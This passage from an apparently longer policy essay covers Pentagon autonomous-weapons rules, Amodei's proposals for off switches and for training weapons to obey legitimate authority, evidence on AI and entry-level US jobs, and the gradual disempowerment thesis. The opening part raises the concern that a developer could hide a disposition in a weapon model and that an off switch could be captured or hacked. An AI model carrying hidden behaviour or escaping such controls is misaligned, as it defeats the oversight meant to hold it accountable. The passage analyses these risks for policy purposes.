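One such rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban fully autonomous weapons or define "appropriate", and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

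In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Outside experts who could also examine training might ease the Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour. But voluntary promises give a court little to enforce, and these apply to the companies that build the models, not to the officials who use them.

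In June, Amodei proposed binding rules for the government. Fully autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. He would also ban both the police and the army from using fully autonomous weapons within the United States. He wants AI companies to have more separation of powers than private firms usually have, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example.

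His two ways of holding a weapon accountable give power to different people. Training the weapon to recognise legitimate authority relies on the developer. The Pentagon can't fully inspect the developer's work, so this brings back the danger of a hidden disposition. An off switch relies on whoever holds it. A president who appoints the whole panel could make sure it never uses the switch, and an enemy who hacked the switch could disarm the country.

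A court may also need hours or days to decide whether an order is lawful, while an attack may be over in minutes. An off switch is therefore better suited to a long deployment than to a single strike, for example when weapons patrol a city for a week. Amodei's proposed ban on domestic use would make that deployment illegal from the start, without anyone having to interpret the weapons' orders.

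## Economic disruption: young workers in the United States

Even a country with sensible rules for military AI could be in trouble if AI put millions of its people out of work. Analysts would have no attacker to watch, so they would have to look for evidence in payrolls, surveys and tax receipts, which also change for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Most of the argument so far concerns young office workers in the United States. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When he repeated the forecast in January 2026, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He also sometimes says "disrupted" instead of "displaced", which is a weaker claim because a worker can keep a disrupted job. For example, a junior lawyer might stay employed but check an AI system's research instead of doing her own.

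### What losing half of these jobs would mean

No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the American labour force at about 170 million people, with roughly 100 million in managerial, professional, sales and office occupations. That group includes nurses and shop assistants, so any estimate of the share doing entry-level office work is a guess. If it is 15%, there are 15 million such jobs, and half of that is 7.5 million.

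The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly the jobs disappear and how long people take to find others:

extra people out of work = jobs lost per year × average years needed to find another job

The table's starting point is the June 2026 unemployment rate of 4.1%, from KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

| Jobs disappear over | Time to find another job | Extra people out of work | Unemployment rate |
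|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Six months | 0.75 million | 4.5% |
| Five years | Two years | 3 million | 5.9% |
| One year | Six months | 3.75 million | 6.3% |
| One to five years | Nobody finds one | 7.5 million by the end | 8.5% |

American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020, so even the rate in the last row has been seen within living memory. The difference is that unemployment fell again after those peaks. Most people would hardly notice the change in the first row, because employers already lay off about 20 million people a year and another 1.5 million would add about 7%. The calculation leaves out jobs lost because the unemployed spend less, and people who give up looking for work, whom the official rate doesn't count.

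### Payrolls since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to affect these workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

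Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure, a 19% gap, comes from comparing the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs, which does not mean it fell by 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%.

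Brynjolfsson and colleagues used older workers as a check, because a collapse in demand for software should have hurt programmers of 45 as well as those of 23. The researchers also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, and the result barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help them do the work. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them.

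Education is a more serious problem for the study. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, the difference halved to about 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, which could explain part of the decline without AI. But AI may also be replacing the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

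The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. According to Klement's *Graduating in the age of AI*, a separate Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker supports the general pattern. It found that in the most exposed industries, employment had fallen among 22-to-24-year-olds but not among more experienced workers, although some of these trends began in the pandemic.

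Suppose that 5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 held exposed jobs in late 2022 and that the ADP figures applied to all of them. About 4.45 million would hold such jobs now, compared with 5.5 million if exposed jobs had grown as fast as other jobs. That is a shortfall of about a million, though many of the people affected will have found other work.

The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. At that rate it would reach 50% in about 2033, three years after the end of Amodei's range. The gap measures something slightly different from his forecast, but the comparison suggests that the forecast will come true only if the losses accelerate. He expects them to, because the models keep improving.

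### Remote work as a rival explanation

Most office jobs that AI can help with are jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that other researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners learn less and are harder to supervise when their colleagues are elsewhere, so a firm with many remote staff has reason to hire experienced workers instead.

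Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They gave each occupation a score for exposure to AI and another for remote work. Each score alone predicted the fall in junior hiring about equally well. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by around five percentage points more in occupations that were two standard deviations higher on either score. When the researchers included both scores in the same calculation, the effect of remote work stayed about the same, while the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

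The effects of AI exposure and remote work are difficult to separate because the two overlap so much. The rank correlation between their scores is 0.77. If it behaves like an ordinary correlation, remote work accounts for about 59% of the variation in AI exposure (0.77 squared), and only the other 41% can be used to estimate AI's separate effect. The researchers tested whether errors in the AI score could have caused AI's effect to be attributed to remote work, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

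The timing also favours their explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But the decline may have continued for a different reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, and then kept falling for more than three years.

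Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. Young workers in that data lost ground even in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the datasets. Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and a data company's classification of who is junior, while the ADP records give workers' ages.

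The two causes, remote work and AI, may also work together. Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine can process, which made them easier to hand to AI later. If so, any division of the blame between the two is partly arbitrary.

Whether remote work or AI is behind the decline in early-career hiring matters for policy. A comment on the research, quoted in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, calls remote work a "much more manageable problem" because employers can reorganise training and mentoring. Better mentoring would help beginners less if an AI system did their tasks more cheaply, and AI's effect could grow with each new model.

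### A summer without a spike

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Graduates' unemployment is always nearly two points higher in summer, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, who face the same general economy.

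Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment. They then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". The broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no statistically significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence linking unemployment to remote work.

Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it could easily miss a slow decline. If AI had been reducing junior hiring since 2023, the summers used for comparison would already include part of the effect. The survey also reaches few people in such a narrow group. With 2,000 graduates in each summer and an unemployment rate of around 7%, the margin of error on the difference between two summers would be about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. The survey also counts a graduate who wanted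 to be an analyst but works in a café as employed. The result is therefore compatible with the ADP study, in which young people's employment grew outside the exposed occupations.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be causing the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. It adds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. The rise in unemployment across both groups does suggest a general slowdown. The growth in those occupations is weaker evidence, since an occupation can grow while it stops hiring beginners, which is roughly what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

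Slow adoption is another reason to expect small effects in the early years. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so its newer figures are not strictly comparable. The 3.7% figure also counts a large employer the same as a corner shop, and surveys of workers have since put use at close to 50%.

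The fall in junior hiring looks real, and AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody has shown how much. Nothing in the current figures is a threat to national security.

### Why recovery might be harder

Economists who are relaxed about automation can point to farming. Around 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and now a few per cent do, yet most people who want a job have one. Machines don't necessarily reduce employment even in the occupation they change:

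jobs = amount of work customers want × share of it that people still do

If AI takes over half of a job, demand has to double to keep employment steady. At 90%, demand has to grow tenfold, and at 99%, a hundredfold. Farming reached the point where demand could no longer keep up, because people can eat only so much, and farmers' children went to work in factories and later in offices.

Amodei thinks AI will make it harder for displaced workers to move into other work. It is arriving much faster than tractors did, and it affects many kinds of thinking at once. A trainee who loses a place in finance might once have tried law or consulting, but AI is learning all three. It is also likely to be good at whatever new jobs appear. Developers find the gaps in a model's abilities and train the next one to fill them, so the parts of a job still left to people may not last. He also worries that AI is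 overtaking people roughly in order of ability, from lowest to highest, which retraining can't easily fix.

He is less convincing on how long physical and personal jobs will last. He expects AI to speed up robotics, but robots still have to be built and paid for. He admits he is less sure about jobs that depend on the human touch. He notes that some people already find a chatbot more patient than a therapist, but that is weak evidence about nurses or childminders.

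Economists also argue from comparative advantage that even if AI is better at everything, people can still do the work at which they are least bad, while AI does what it does best. Amodei accepts the logic but replies that trading with people may not be worth the trouble, or may pay them very little. If an AI system can do an hour of somebody's work for $1, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than about $1 for it. So even if comparative advantage guarantees that people have work, their pay may be too low to live on.

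New businesses may also create jobs, which the ADP data may undercount because the main sample follows only firms that existed throughout the period and ADP's clients tend to be large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation does. It separates existing firms from new entrants in 84 industries between 1978 and 1998, when computers were spreading through offices. If AI follows that pattern, the early figures will look worse than the eventual outcome, and analysts will need to track jobs at new firms before concluding that the losses are permanent.

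### From lost jobs to a security threat

Mass unemployment can bring down a government, but it doesn't always. In the early 1930s, about a quarter of American workers and nearly a third of German workers were unemployed. American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, while German democracy collapsed. In the risk formula, the difference was largely in vulnerability, which includes how much people trusted their institutions and whether they expected help.

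If AI works as well as Amodei expects, the United States should be able to afford to help the people affected. Supporting 7.5 million people at $40,000 each would cost $300 billion a year. He thinks AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20% a year, and 10% of American output is about $3 trillion. In June, Amodei proposed wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs, tax incentives for firms that keep their staff, and, if demand for labour falls permanently, a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous". He also thinks public hostility to data centres comes largely from wider economic anxiety, which would make that hostility an early political effect of the anxiety.

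Whether the support arrives depends on who has political influence, and wealth could shift that. In January, Amodei imagined AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. A founder who owned a tenth of that would have $3 trillion, equal to about 10% of American GDP, or five times Rockefeller's share. Amodei was already concerned that data centres accounted for so much of the country's growth. The government has reason to protect the companies, which in turn have reason not to criticise it. Their owners could legally block a tax that the unemployed depended on.

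Ordinary people have another kind of influence, because the state needs their work and their money. Individual income and payroll taxes provide roughly 85% of American federal revenue, so a government that destroys its citizens' livelihoods also cuts its own income. A general strike can stop the country. Forethought warned that revenue from a few AI companies would weaken that constraint. Automated soldiers and officials would also replace the last people able to refuse orders.

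### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) generalized this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, claiming that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without a coup, a war or an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists. On their account, AI would remove that need and much of the reason to look after people.

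Competition drives the process, as in the gradual handover of decisions to AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Suppose companies that leave decisions to AI grow 5% faster each year than companies that keep people in charge. If each group starts with half the market, the first will have about 73% after 20 years, even if no one wants that result.

Losses in one area also make it harder to recover in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence laws. A state that no longer needs taxpayers has less reason to resist the companies, and media written and recommended by AI can persuade people that nothing is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe, because people would have no way left to reverse it.

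One objection is that people who contribute little labour can still have plenty of power. Retired Americans mostly don't work, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy. These examples show that good institutions can outlast the economic need for people's labour for a while, but not that they can survive without it. Norway still depends on its people to run hospitals and staff the army, and American pensioners have children who work.

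Another objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would prevent disempowerment. They could warn people early, explain what a proposed law would do and negotiate on their behalf. People might also own shares in the companies that replaced them. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, and a national fund that paid every citizen a dividend would help a great deal. But an AI adviser can't give people bargaining power, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could stop paying the dividend.

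The theory is also hard to test. It predicts a slow change with no obvious culprit, so a supporter can read almost any delegation to AI as part of it. Many such steps are harmless or reversible. For example, a company that regrets automating its accounts can hire accountants again. The argument seems strongest in its claim about timing, that people can protect their position with laws, taxes and ownership while the economy still needs them, but will find it much harder afterwards.

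### Signs of danger

An analyst needs to know roughly how much change is normal. "Money" describes a study of how far the mix of occupations had shifted 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shift was not very different from those that followed earlier technologies, or from the shift in a period beginning in 2016 with no new technology to explain it. A simple way to measure such a shift is to add up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 7% and carers rise from 5% to 8%, the shift is 3%. The study is about a year old, so someone should repeat it.

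| Indicator | Ordinary adjustment | Sign of danger | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of those affected | Mostly beginners | Experienced workers too | Clear gap at 22 to 25, uncertain at 26 to 30, no comparable gap above |
| How jobs disappear | Firms hire less | Mass layoffs, followed by long unemployment | Less hiring, no rise in departures |
| Pay | Rises with output | Falls in real terms while output grows | Base pay little affected by AI exposure |
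| Mix of occupations | Changes at the usual pace | Changes several times faster | Usual pace in 2025 |
| Source of public revenue | Mostly people's incomes | Mostly a few AI companies | Mostly people's incomes |

The first row deserves the closest attention. At firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed from 2021, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 7 points relative to the least exposed. At firms they could follow from 2018, the fall was 5 points and could be due to chance. If the gap is moving up the age range, that shift should become clearer over the next year or two. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the results by age and exposure every month, often enough to detect it.

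None of these employment studies proposes a level at which disruption becomes dangerous, and there doesn't seem to be an agreed threshold elsewhere. Governments set thresholds for ordinary recessions. In the United States, a state must extend unemployment benefits if at least 5% of its insured workers are claiming them and that rate is at least 120% of its average for the same season in the previous two years. AI developers use similar if-then rules in their safety frameworks.

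The benefits rule would probably miss the problem in the ADP data, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. A rule for AI would also have to count hiring. A government might, for example, start wage insurance once the employment gap passed 10% for workers in their thirties, or once people laid off from exposed jobs were taking twice as long as usual to find work. Those numbers are arbitrary, as 5% is to some extent, but officials can adjust them as evidence comes in.

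Such a rule would be harder to write for political influence. Tax receipts and fortunes are easy to count, but they don't show whether a government still listens to people it no longer needs. By the time it had clearly stopped listening, the people with the most reason to act would have little power to make it follow its own rule. That is a reason to pass laws on taxes and ownership well before the figures in the last row of the table begin to change.
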